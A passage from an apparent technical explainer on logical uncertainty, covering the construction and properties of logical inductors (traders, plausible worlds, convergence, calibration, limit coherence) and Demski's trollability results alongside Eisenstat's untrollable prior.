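Writing 0.301 into the program would be enough to pass, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general test. They call a set of sentences an *irreducible pattern* with probability p if it meets three conditions. A quick program can recognise the members, ZFC settles every member, and no quick program can pick out members with noticeably different odds. To make the last condition exact, let a program of k bits select members of the set, and let r be the fraction of the first m selected sentences that ZFC proves. There must be a constant c such that, for every such program and every m of at least 3,

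|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

This allows about as much deviation as chance would produce. If flips of a biased coin decided which sentences were provable, the set would meet the condition with probability 1. A program passes the general test if its probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the test. It judges a sentence by searching short programs for a class that contains the sentence and has had a steady frequency of provable members. It also searches for subclasses with a different frequency, which count against the class. It measures a frequency by running a proof search on the earlier members in order, and it stops counting at the first one the search has not settled in the time available. An independent sentence would stop the count permanently, so the algorithm needs the condition that ZFC settles every member.

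For a single sentence ψ, Garrabrant and colleagues consider the sequence ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on, whose members are all equivalent. The algorithm's probabilities tend to 1 if ZFC proves ψ and to 0 if ZFC refutes it. If ZFC does neither, the researchers could not say whether the probabilities converge. In the conference version, they add that the probabilities are not guaranteed to obey the usual laws of probability, even in the limit. Logical induction, published later in 2016, combines this kind of learning with probabilities that converge and obey those laws in the limit.

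### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

In logical induction, the reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. On each day n, a program sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence φ. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The program also prices sentences that will never be settled, though a more limited market could leave them out.

A *trader* is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares each day. It might buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents, at a net cost of 60 cents. A trader is *efficient* if it produces its orders for day n in time bounded by some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. It need not estimate which sentences are true. One simple trader compares the prices of φ and ¬¬φ, buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

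A trader's orders may depend on current and past prices, but only continuously, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this rule with a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth buying, and otherwise it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched sides exactly at 50 cents would leave no price at which buying and selling balanced. If its orders change gradually from buying to selling, at some price it does neither.

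A trader usually holds shares in sentences that are still unproved, so the theory values them using *plausible worlds*. A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true. In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus $1 for each share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each share it has sold in such a sentence. Early on, some plausible worlds are mathematically absurd, because the deductive process has not yet ruled them out.

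A trader *exploits* the market if there is a limit to its losses but no limit to its gains. More precisely, the values of its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, must have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 100. By day 99, the trader has spent $49.50, and the sentence may still be false in some plausible world, where the trader's net worth would be −$49.50. On day 100, the sentence becomes true in every plausible world. The trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are now worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

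Buying "PA is consistent" in the same way would not exploit a market based on PA's theorems, because worlds where the sentence is false always remain plausible, so the trader's possible loss keeps growing.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. Yuan describes this as a weak version of the rule that no bookmaker should be able to sell a reasoner a set of bets that is sure to lose. The weak version requires only that a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

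### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their construction combines all the efficient traders into one and then sets prices at which the combined trader makes almost nothing:

1. List the efficient traders. A program can do this by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and cutting off each program's run when it reaches the number of steps the polynomial allows.
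2. Make a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. This version scales down any orders that could take its losses past b dollars in some plausible world. Checking this takes a finite computation, because the trader has dealt in finitely many sentences and Dₙ is finite.
3. Add all the versions together, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so quickly that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted versions does too, and the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of those unlimited gains.
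4. Each day, find prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves some point where it is. Here, each point in the cube is a list of prices, with one dimension for each sentence the combined trader might trade that day. The map raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. The trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the map leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost $0, so it cannot profit in any world. A search through lists of fractions eventually finds prices close enough to these.

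Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1/2 + $1/4 + $1/8 + … = $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The combined trader is not efficient, but the construction only requires it to be computable, which it is, as Oscar Cunningham notes in a comment under Yuan's post.

The construction does not depend on which sentences are true. It uses the deductive process only at the second step, to determine which worlds are still plausible, and it works even if that process lists false sentences. The construction is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal. They leave open whether faster methods could work along the same lines.

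### The indicator Thm(φ)

To show that the prices are good forecasts, we need to compare them with outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues define the outcome for a sentence φ as

Thm(φ) = 1 if Γ proves φ, and Thm(φ) = 0 otherwise.

Provability replaces truth here, because a 1 means that Γ proves the sentence, whereas in weather forecasting it would mean that it rained.

The definition treats independent sentences oddly. If Γ proves neither φ nor ¬φ, Thm is 0 for both. A forecaster who gives each 50% would seem to be 50 percentage points too high on both, even though the two probabilities should add up to 1. This problem doesn't arise when a consistent Γ settles φ, because exactly one of φ and ¬φ then has a Thm value of 1. Each result below that uses Thm therefore requires Γ to settle every sentence in the sequence.

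The results concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can write out. A sentence can be easy to write even when settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. Most of the results are about Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, and day n may come long before the deductive process reaches that sentence.

### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

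*Provability induction* is the simplest of these results. If Γ proves every sentence φₙ in the sequence, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, and if Γ refutes every sentence, it tends to 0. The result therefore applies only when Γ decides every sentence in the same direction.

The proofs can come arbitrarily late. The first might appear after a day and the second after a thousand years. Even so, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could profit. If Pₙ(φₙ) kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk. This strategy works only because every φₙ it buys is eventually proved.

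Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the position of the mathematician G. H. Hardy when Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him many formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before verifying it.

The theorem gives no date by which the prices must be good. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on day 23, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether they meet the definition.

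### Digits that look random

Provability induction does not help with a sequence that mixes true and false sentences unpredictably. The main example in *Logical Induction* is

"the Ack(n, n)-th digit of π is a 7",

where Ack is the Ackermann function, another very fast-growing function. In the usual version, Ack(1, 1) = 3, Ack(2, 2) = 7 and Ack(3, 3) = 61, while Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. PA settles every sentence in the sequence, because each one calls only for a finite calculation.

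The theorem on learning *pseudorandom frequencies* applies to sequences in which Γ proves or disproves every sentence. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of theorems tends to p among the sentences chosen by any efficient method that selects infinitely many of them. The method may depend on market prices and may give sentences fractional weights. For any such pseudorandom sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

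If the digits of π at these positions are pseudorandom, the price of the nth sentence on day n is close to 10 cents when n is large. Once the deductive process has worked out the digit, the price moves towards $1 if the digit is a 7 and towards $0 otherwise.

In a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, the diagonal, where row n meets column n, approaches 10%, while every row ends up at 0 or 1. Both can be true because each row takes longer than the last to settle.

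The result depends on an assumption about π. Yuan wrote in 2016 that whether π is normal in base 10 was a wide-open problem. Normality would imply that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run, but even normality would not be enough here, because the positions given by the Ackermann function are such a small part of the expansion.

The proof of the theorem shows why the sentences have to be settled. Suppose the prices keep falling noticeably below p. A trader buys whenever this happens, and since a fraction p of its shares eventually pay out, it makes a profit on average. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share's worth of sentences not yet known to be settled. When the deductive process settles a sentence, part of this allowance becomes free for new purchases. An independent sentence would tie up part of the allowance forever, and enough of them would stop the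 trading.

### The program that outputs 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Γ cannot prove that it always does. Such a program is easy to construct when Γ is PA. On input n, the program finds the Ack(n, n)-th digit of π and prints the remainder after dividing that digit by 3. But if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA, it prints 3 instead.

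PA is consistent, so the program never prints 3. For each particular n, PA proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, since simulating the program's run is enough to prove this. PA does not prove that this holds for every n, because that would prove PA's consistency.

Provability induction applies to the particular cases but not to the general statement, which PA never settles. On day n, a logical inductor for PA assigns a probability close to 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", even if no computer could run the program long enough to produce that output.

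For each n, PA proves one of the three claims that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, and disproves the other two. Four digits (0, 3, 6 and 9) leave remainder 0 when divided by 3, three leave remainder 1 and three leave remainder 2, so if the digits are pseudorandom, the three prices on day n are close to 40, 30 and 30 cents. A separate theorem guarantees that the sum of these prices tends to $1 whether or not the digits are pseudorandom, because PA proves for each n that exactly one of the claims holds. The price of the true claim eventually goes to $1 and the other two go to $0.

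### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Recurring calibration* is a version of this for logical inductors, and it requires Γ to settle every sentence in the sequence. Suppose that Pₙ(φₙ) is between 79% and 81% on infinitely many days, and consider the sentences priced in that range. If the fraction of them that Γ proves tends to a limit, the limit is also between 79% and 81%. If the fraction keeps moving, it still has a limit point in that range, meaning a value that it comes arbitrarily close to again and again. (The exact statement gives prices near the ends of the range partial weight, so that a trader can check the condition continuously.)

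Calibration alone is a low bar. If half the sentences are like "1 + 1 = 2" and half are like "1 + 1 = 3", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and of no use. *Recurring unbiasedness* rules this out. It also requires Γ to settle every sentence, and it concerns the average error on a selection,

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − Thm(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − Thm(φₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights w₁, w₂, … must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, and an efficient program must be able to compute them from the market prices. By the theorem, 0 is a limit point of this average, so if the average converges, it converges to 0. The forecaster who always says 50% fails this test, because a simple program can select sentences like "1 + 1 = 2", on which the forecasts are always 50 points too low.

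In the comments under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the creators of logical induction, wrote that a logical inductor can, in a certain sense, use analogies as mathematicians do. If corresponding sentences in two efficient sequences are hard to settle but usually agree in truth value, the inductor's prices for them come to match, except where a difference makes for better predictions. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies between fields come as neat lists of matching sentences.

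The theorem guarantees a limit point but not convergence because of sequences like the one Garrabrant and colleagues call "clusters". Its sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in the kth block are true if the Ack(k, k)-th digit of π is even, and all are false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But when a block ends, it makes up at least 90% of the sequence so far, so the 50% forecasts look at least 40 points too low after a true block and at least 40 points too high after a false one. The average error may swing back and forth forever, passing through 0 on the way.

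The theorem *Unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees that the average error on a selection of sentences converges to 0 when the reasoner learns the earlier answers in time. Γ must settle every sentence in the sequence, and the selected sentences must also be far enough apart that a program can work out each outcome, within a suitable time limit, before the next forecast is due. No computable deadline works for all the sentences PA settles, so the theorem applies only to sequences that have a workable deadline of their own.

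A stronger form of the pseudorandomness theorem deals with the clusters by testing the sequence only with selections that put limited weight on sentences whose answers won't be available for some time. Γ must again decide each sentence. If the digits are unpredictable, the blocks behave like independent coin flips on these selections, and the price of the nth sentence on day n does tend to 50%.

### Consistency without soundness

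These theorems assume that Γ is consistent, but not that it is sound. Consistency ensures that some world always remains plausible. If Γ proves φ, then φ eventually becomes true in every plausible world, and a share in φ is worth $1. The proofs use no other fact about φ, so they hold whether φ is true or false.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention soundness only in passing, in a result about how fast prices converge. They show that no program can compute, for every theorem and margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Anyone with such a program could use it to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible. They add that if Γ were sound, the program would also solve the halting problem.

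The consistent but unsound theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves every sentence of the form "some proof of 0 = 1 from PA has more than n symbols", because anyone with one proof of a contradiction can pad it to any length. All these sentences are false. By provability induction, a logical inductor for this theory still gives the nth one a probability close to 1 by day n, so its forecasts on this sequence become almost perfect when scored by Thm.

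The same inductor would still end up with the right answers about the digits of π, which even this theory settles correctly.

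## Does belief in a never-settled sentence come to rest?

A proof of φ should raise its probability to 1, and a refutation should lower it to 0. If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, the probability still changes, because other theorems bear on φ. Someone may prove that φ implies a surprising claim, or that a plausible claim implies φ. Such theorems never run out, so it isn't obvious that the probability ever stops changing.

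Abram Demski gives a real example in the post *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. ZF neither proves nor refutes the axiom of choice (if ZF is consistent), but people who learn about the Banach–Tarski theorem may well become less inclined to believe the axiom.

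### Halving the odds

Suppose a reasoner gives φ and ψ a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. The four combinations of true and false then have probability 1/4 each. A proof of "φ implies ψ" rules out the combination in which φ is true and ψ is false. The usual Bayesian response is conditioning, which drops that combination and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1. Three equally likely combinations remain, and φ is true in one of them, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

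The odds of φ have gone from 1:1 to 1:2. If the reasoner then learns that φ implies a second sentence, also independent and with probability 1/2, the odds halve again to 1:4, a probability of 1/5. A third such sentence lowers the probability of φ to 1/9, and after ten it is 1/1025.

Implications in the other direction raise the probability of φ again. Learning that χ implies φ, where χ is independent and has probability 1/2, removes half of the cases in which φ is false and so doubles the odds of φ. Three such theorems raise its probability from 1/9 back to 1/2, and seven more raise it to 128/129.

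A later proof of ψ would undo the first step, because "φ implies ψ" gives the reasoner no information once ψ is known. Anyone who wants to keep the probability of φ low therefore has to keep finding new sentences.

### What a troll can do

Demski calls a reasoner *trollable* if someone can push its beliefs up and down at will just by choosing which proofs to show it, without ever lying. The simplest version of the theorem is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It assumes that:

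- a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities;
- the probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not";
- no theorem of PA has probability 0;
- the reasoner conditions on each theorem it sees.

Then, for any sentence φ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can use a suitable sequence of PA's theorems to drive that probability as close to 0 or to 1 as it likes.

To push φ down, the troll looks for a theorem ψ that the reasoner has not yet seen and considers at most 50% likely given φ. Since PA proves ψ, it also proves "φ implies ψ". This is a trivial consequence of ψ, but a reasoner who doesn't know ψ takes it as evidence about φ. Every case in which φ is false survives the update, and at most half of the cases in which φ is true do, so the new odds are

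P(φ ∧ ψ) / P(¬φ) ≤ ½ · P(φ) / P(¬φ).

A suitable ψ always exists. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given φ, every sentence that PA refutes would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then answer "yes" to every sentence above 1/2 and "no" to the rest, and it would be right about every sentence PA proves or refutes. But no program that always answers can do this. By Gödel's method, there is a sentence σ equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to σ". If the program answers "no", PA proves σ from the record of the run, and if it answers "yes", PA refutes σ, so the program is wrong in both cases.

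To raise φ's probability, the troll applies the same trick to ¬φ. The updated probabilities still meet the theorem's assumptions, so the troll can repeat these steps indefinitely. Some sentences must keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 throughout, since otherwise a program could sort theorems from refutable sentences by waiting to see whether each one's probability reached 0 or 1. The troll can push the probability of such a sentence below 1%, then above 99%, then below 0.1%, and so on forever. Along the way, it can also show the reasoner all the remaining theorems of PA, so that the reasoner eventually sees every theorem.

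Demski was mainly interested in a reasoner that trusts PA's proofs and conditions on "PA proves ψ" instead of on ψ itself. This changes which sentences a troll can move. The troll can push the probability of φ as low as it likes if the reasoner's probability for "PA refutes φ" is strictly between 0 and 1, and as high as it likes if the same is true of "PA proves φ". Demski shows that a troll can add extra theorems to any sequence of updates so that some probabilities never converge.

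### Does it matter, and can the reasoner avoid it?

Demski points out that the same methods work on sentences that PA settles later, in response to the objection that beliefs about sentences no proof will ever settle may not matter much. A troll could lower a theorem's probability to one in a million the day before proving it. Even without a troll, a reasoner that chooses which proofs to look for next could mislead itself in the same way.

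However, the theorem concerns the worst order of proofs. A reader commenting on Demski's post suggested that if each theorem that lowers φ's probability came with one that raises it, the probability would only fluctuate within a limited range. Demski leaves open whether the probabilities converge for some broad class of reasonable orders.

A reasoner could avoid the theorem by not conditioning on proofs. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, a follow-up from May 2016, Demski explains why this is unattractive. If a reasoner expects its future self to respond to new information in some way other than conditioning, then by its present beliefs it expects to do worse, so it would switch back to conditioning if it could rewrite its own rules.

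The follow-up also explains why such a reasoner wouldn't anticipate the problem. Any computable set of probabilities assigns probability zero to the actual collection of theorems as a whole. The reasoner regards a troll's success as a run of extraordinary luck and doesn't expect it to continue, however long it lasts.

Another suggestion, from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was that the reasoner should consider where its information comes from. Someone who sees only blue balls from a pit will draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend is picking balls at random or choosing only blue ones. Similarly, a reasoner that expected a troll to show it evidence against φ might not need to change its mind when the evidence arrived.

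Demski argued in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that predicting the troll doesn't work in general, even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll and the troll lists theorems in a predictable order. Someone who tries to build in good enough predictions ends up with probabilities that are uncomputable or incoherent, or with predictions too weak for the reasoner to grow confident of a pattern that always holds.

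### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018, Demski published a construction by Sam Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It takes account of how information arrives, but its predictions are weak. It works as follows:

1. Give every sentence φ a positive weight μ(φ), so that all the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights. Keep drawing forever, rejecting any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
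3. Let the probability of φ be the chance that φ appears anywhere in the sequence.

Demski had already proposed a prior much like this one. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When someone proves "φ implies ψ", the reasoner conditions on "the next sentence in the sequence was 'φ implies ψ'", which is more specific than the implication itself. Later draws use the same weights as before, and the proof only rules out sentences that contradict it.

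This gives every sentence a minimum probability. As long as the sentences proved so far don't refute φ, it could be the next one drawn, and the chance of that is at least μ(φ). Likewise, if they don't prove φ, ¬φ could be next, so φ's probability is at most 1 − μ(¬φ). If φ and ¬φ each have a weight of 0.01, no troll can push φ's probability below 1% or above 99% until a proof settles it.

To see the difference from ordinary conditioning, take the first example again, and suppose for simplicity that φ, ¬φ, ψ and ¬ψ have equal weights and that no other sentence is ever drawn. After a proof that φ implies ψ, there are four equally likely next draws:

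- φ makes φ true.
- ¬φ makes φ false.
- ¬ψ also makes φ false, because φ would imply ψ.
- ψ leaves φ open, with an even chance either way.

The probability of φ is now 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 under ordinary conditioning. With two fresh sentences of the same weight, it falls to 7/24 (about 0.29), compared with 1/5, and with three it falls to 15/64 (about 0.23), compared with 1/9. It would still tend to 0 if the troll had infinitely many sentences as heavy as φ, but the weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can be that heavy.

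The probabilities also converge for sentences that are never settled. Let φ be such a sentence. Some finite set of never-settled sentences has all but a tiny part of their total weight, and we can choose this set to include φ and ¬φ. There are only finitely many ways to assign true and false to the set, so eventually the reasoner has seen every theorem that rules one out. The sentences outside the set that will be settled later have less and less total weight as time passes. Eventually, the random sequence will almost certainly reach φ or ¬φ before any sentence outside the set, and further theorems can hardly change the probability of φ.

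Because the argument doesn't depend on the order of the proofs, two reasoners with the same weights who eventually see the same theorems converge to the same probabilities.

### What the prior gives up

The floor is very low for most sentences, because at most 100 can have a weight of 1% or more, and only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive level. For the rest, a troll may still be able to move belief across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, although it can't keep the belief swinging forever.

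The prior also wrongly makes the reasoner certain that it will one day learn the answer to every mathematical question, because every sentence or its negation eventually appears in the random sequence. If the reasoner only ever sees theorems of PA, it never learns the answers to the questions PA leaves open. Its probabilities still converge, but it never learns that some questions will stay open.

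Demski's main criticism, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), is that the prior is "dumb". A reasoner using it doesn't look for hidden rules behind the theorems it has seen. If there is a general law, the reasoner expects to be told it directly at some point. A thousand proved instances of a pattern may do little to raise the probability it gives the next one, whereas a logical inductor would learn to expect it.

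Appel tried to repair this in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a post from February 2018. In Eisenstat's prior, the only constraint on the random sequence is the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Appel's version adds randomly drawn programs as constraints, each of which accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit. It drops any program that rejects the theorems seen so far, so the surviving programs should come to reflect real patterns. Appel admits that some of the argument is "handwaving" and describes a flaw that turned up later. A constraint that really holds can sometimes reject both φ and ¬φ as the next sentence. The prior would then drop the constraint, so it predicts that even a correct pattern will eventually fail.

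There may be no full repair. Demski's 2020 post sketches an argument, labelled "Theorem(/Conjecture)", about a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another. The listener can't have all of the following:

- some initial probability for every list of statements that a program could produce;
- complete trust in whatever the speaker asserts;
- probabilities for each sentence and its negation that add up to at most 1;
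- probabilities that a program can compute.

Suppose the speaker lists theorems of PA. A listener with the first property eventually becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker will list all of them. Since the listener trusts the speaker, it must give every theorem a probability above 1/2, and therefore every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program that computed these probabilities could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. Demski notes that this argument isn't directly about trolling. The argument does suggest that Eisenstat's prior is computable partly because it learns so little.

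### Buying low and selling high

Logical inductors, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, avoid the problem without modeling where proofs come from. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges, even if the theory never proves or disproves it.

Suppose the price of φ never converges. Then there are two levels, say 40 cents and 60 cents, such that the price is below the lower one on infinitely many days and above the higher one on infinitely many others. A trader can buy a share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60 cents, and repeat this forever, earning at least 20 cents each time.

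The full proof has to deal with two complications. Traders' orders must depend continuously on prices, so the trader buys gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. It also has to limit its risk. A trader that bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would make a profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader always holds between zero shares and one. They show that its cash on day n is at least

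−p + (ε/2) × (the total number of shares it has bought and sold by day n).

If the price keeps swinging, the total grows without limit and so does the cash, while the trader is never more than p dollars in debt. Any share it still holds is worth at least $0 in every plausible world. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the assumption that the market is a logical inductor.

The trader profits from changes in φ's price, whether or not φ is ever settled. This is why the theorem covers never-settled sentences, unlike the results on calibration and pseudorandom sequences.

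The theorem also holds for every deductive process, including one in which a troll chooses each day's theorems after looking at all the earlier prices. As long as the troll is a program, its choices form a deductive process, and the construction of a logical inductor works for that process too.

| | Ordinary conditioning | Eisenstat's prior | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a proof of ψ | conditions on ψ | conditions on "ψ came next" | sets new prices that efficient traders cannot exploit |
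| Respects "and", "or" and "not" | at every stage | at every stage | in the limit |
| Probability of a never-settled sentence | can swing forever, coming as close as the troll likes to 0 and 1 | converges, and stays within fixed bounds | converges |
| Effect of the order of proofs | can prevent convergence | none on the limit | cannot prevent convergence |
| Learning patterns before the proofs arrive | depends on the starting probabilities | very limited | guaranteed for patterns that an efficient program can write out |

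A logical inductor does not update by conditioning, so Demski's worry about a reasoner that wants to rewrite its own rules may apply to it. Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer this worry by proving that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, which gives it less reason to interfere with those future beliefs.

A troll can still move the price to some extent. The convergence theorem allows any finite number of swings and gives no date by which they must end, so a price that has stayed near 30 cents for a million days may still move to 80.

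## What probability does a sentence get if it is never settled?

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor converges, even if Γ never settles it. A share in an unsettled sentence never pays out, so it isn't obvious what determines the price it converges to.

The probability of a sentence that is never settled depends partly on what Γ proves about its relation to other sentences, because traders can profit from prices that ignore those facts. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case in which PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. For example, φ could be "PA is consistent" and ψ could be "ZFC is inconsistent". PA proves that any contradiction in PA would also give a contradiction in ZFC, so it proves "φ or ψ". If PA is sound and ZFC is consistent, PA proves neither sentence separately.

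Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in every such world. The trader is at least $5 ahead, although none of its shares will ever pay out. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. In the limit, the two prices must therefore add up to at least $1.

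### Should profit on paper count?

In cash, the trader has lost $5 that it will never get back, and the reasoner who set the prices has gained $5. In the classical betting argument for the laws of probability, a careless bettor faces a real loss, but here the reasoner is careless and makes money.

Setting prices too high does cost the reasoner money. If it prices φ and ¬φ at 60 cents each, a trader can sell it a share of each for a total of $1.20, and keeps all of it if Γ never settles φ. If only cash counts, the reasoner loses nothing by pricing never-settled sentences too low, so the safest price for both φ and ¬φ is zero.

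Those prices would be good forecasts of whether a proof will appear. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market paying only on proof would be a market for provability. Its prices for φ and ¬φ would not have to add up to $1. Plausible worlds fix this, because a trader with one share each of φ and ψ counts as having at least $1 once the process lists "φ or ψ", and at most $1 once it lists "not both φ and ψ".

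It is reasonable to accept the $5 profit because, if Γ is sound, the assignment that gives every sentence its actual truth value is always one of the plausible worlds. A profit in every plausible world is therefore also a profit under the actual truth values, even if nobody ever learns which shares were valuable.

However, the definition of exploitation requires less than this. The trader's losses must be limited in every plausible world, but its gains only have to be unlimited in some of them. A trader can therefore exploit a market through gains that exist only in worlds where a false sentence, such as "PA is inconsistent", is true. One can accept the profit on "φ or ψ" and still doubt that these gains should count. The main defence of counting them is the practical one that, for any finite list of sentences, a program can check which combinations of true and false are still plausible,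 but cannot in general check which one is correct.

### A lottery over completions

A *completion* of Γ is a consistent set of sentences that includes everything Γ proves and, for every sentence, contains either that sentence or its negation. PA has infinitely many completions. One consists of all the true sentences of arithmetic. Others contain the sentence "PA is inconsistent", which is false of the ordinary numbers.

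Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on *limit coherence* states that the limiting probabilities P∞ of a logical inductor form a probability distribution over the completions of Γ:

P∞(φ) = the chance that a randomly drawn completion contains φ.

By a result of Gaifman's from 1964, it is enough to show three things:

- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

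If any of these failed, a trader could exploit the market. Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other and their prices stay near 20 and 30 cents, while "φ or ψ" stays near 60. Each day, a trader can sell a share of "φ or ψ" and buy one share each of φ and ψ, gaining 10 cents. Once the deductive process has listed "not both", the shares the trader owns cancel out what it owes in every plausible world. The argument works whether or not Γ ever settles any of the three sentences.

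Limit coherence also means that if φ provably implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ in the limit. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA. A logical inductor over PA therefore gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability at least as high as that of "ZFC is consistent".

Coherence in the limit is fairly easy to achieve, though. Mercier and colleagues describe a method that starts with PA and goes through all sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless PA together with the sentences accepted so far refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Giving probability 1 to the sentences in the resulting completion of PA and probability 0 to all others satisfies all three conditions. These probabilities are limit computable, since a program can accept each sentence provisionally and revise its choices if it later finds a refutation.

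This method makes the reasoner completely certain about every independent sentence, so conditioning can never change its beliefs about them. Mercier and colleagues therefore also mix several completions, giving each a positive weight. But any mixture of m completions still gives probability 0 to some sentence that PA doesn't refute, because there are always m + 1 mutually exclusive sentences that PA doesn't refute, and each completion can contain at most one of them.

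### Staying away from 0 and 1

Under Cromwell's rule, only logical truths and falsehoods should have probability 1 or 0. A Bayesian who starts at 0 or 1 cannot change that probability by conditioning. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

Logical inductors obey a version of this rule in the limit, although their prices may be 0 or 1 on particular days. Garrabrant and colleagues call the property *non-dogmatism*:

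- If Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.
- If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.

The proof of the first part uses a trader that starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on φ when the price is below 1/2, another 25 cents when the price is below 1/4, another 12.5 cents when it is below 1/8, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share. If the price tended to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares while never spending more than $1 in total. Since Γ doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world where φ is true and every share is worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market. The second part follows by applying the same strategy to ¬φ.

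The trader's gains may be fictional. If φ is "PA is inconsistent", all the shares are worthless and the trader has lost its dollar. It counts as exploiting the market only because it profits in worlds where PA is inconsistent. Anyone who refuses to count such gains therefore cannot use the argument for keeping the probability of "PA is consistent" below 1. The argument for keeping it above 0 still works, because those gains occur in the true world.

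Non-dogmatism doesn't show how close to 0 or 1 a limiting probability may come. The *Occam bounds* relate this to how hard the sentence is to describe. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest description from which a fixed universal computer prints φ. A sentence with a million symbols can still have a small κ if a short program generates it. For each logical inductor, there is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence φ that Γ leaves unsettled,

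C · 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Each extra bit of description halves the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1. The theorem therefore limits how quickly probabilities can approach 0 and 1 as sentences become more complex, but it gives no value for C, so it doesn't provide a numerical bound for any particular sentence.

### Positive probability for a whole theory

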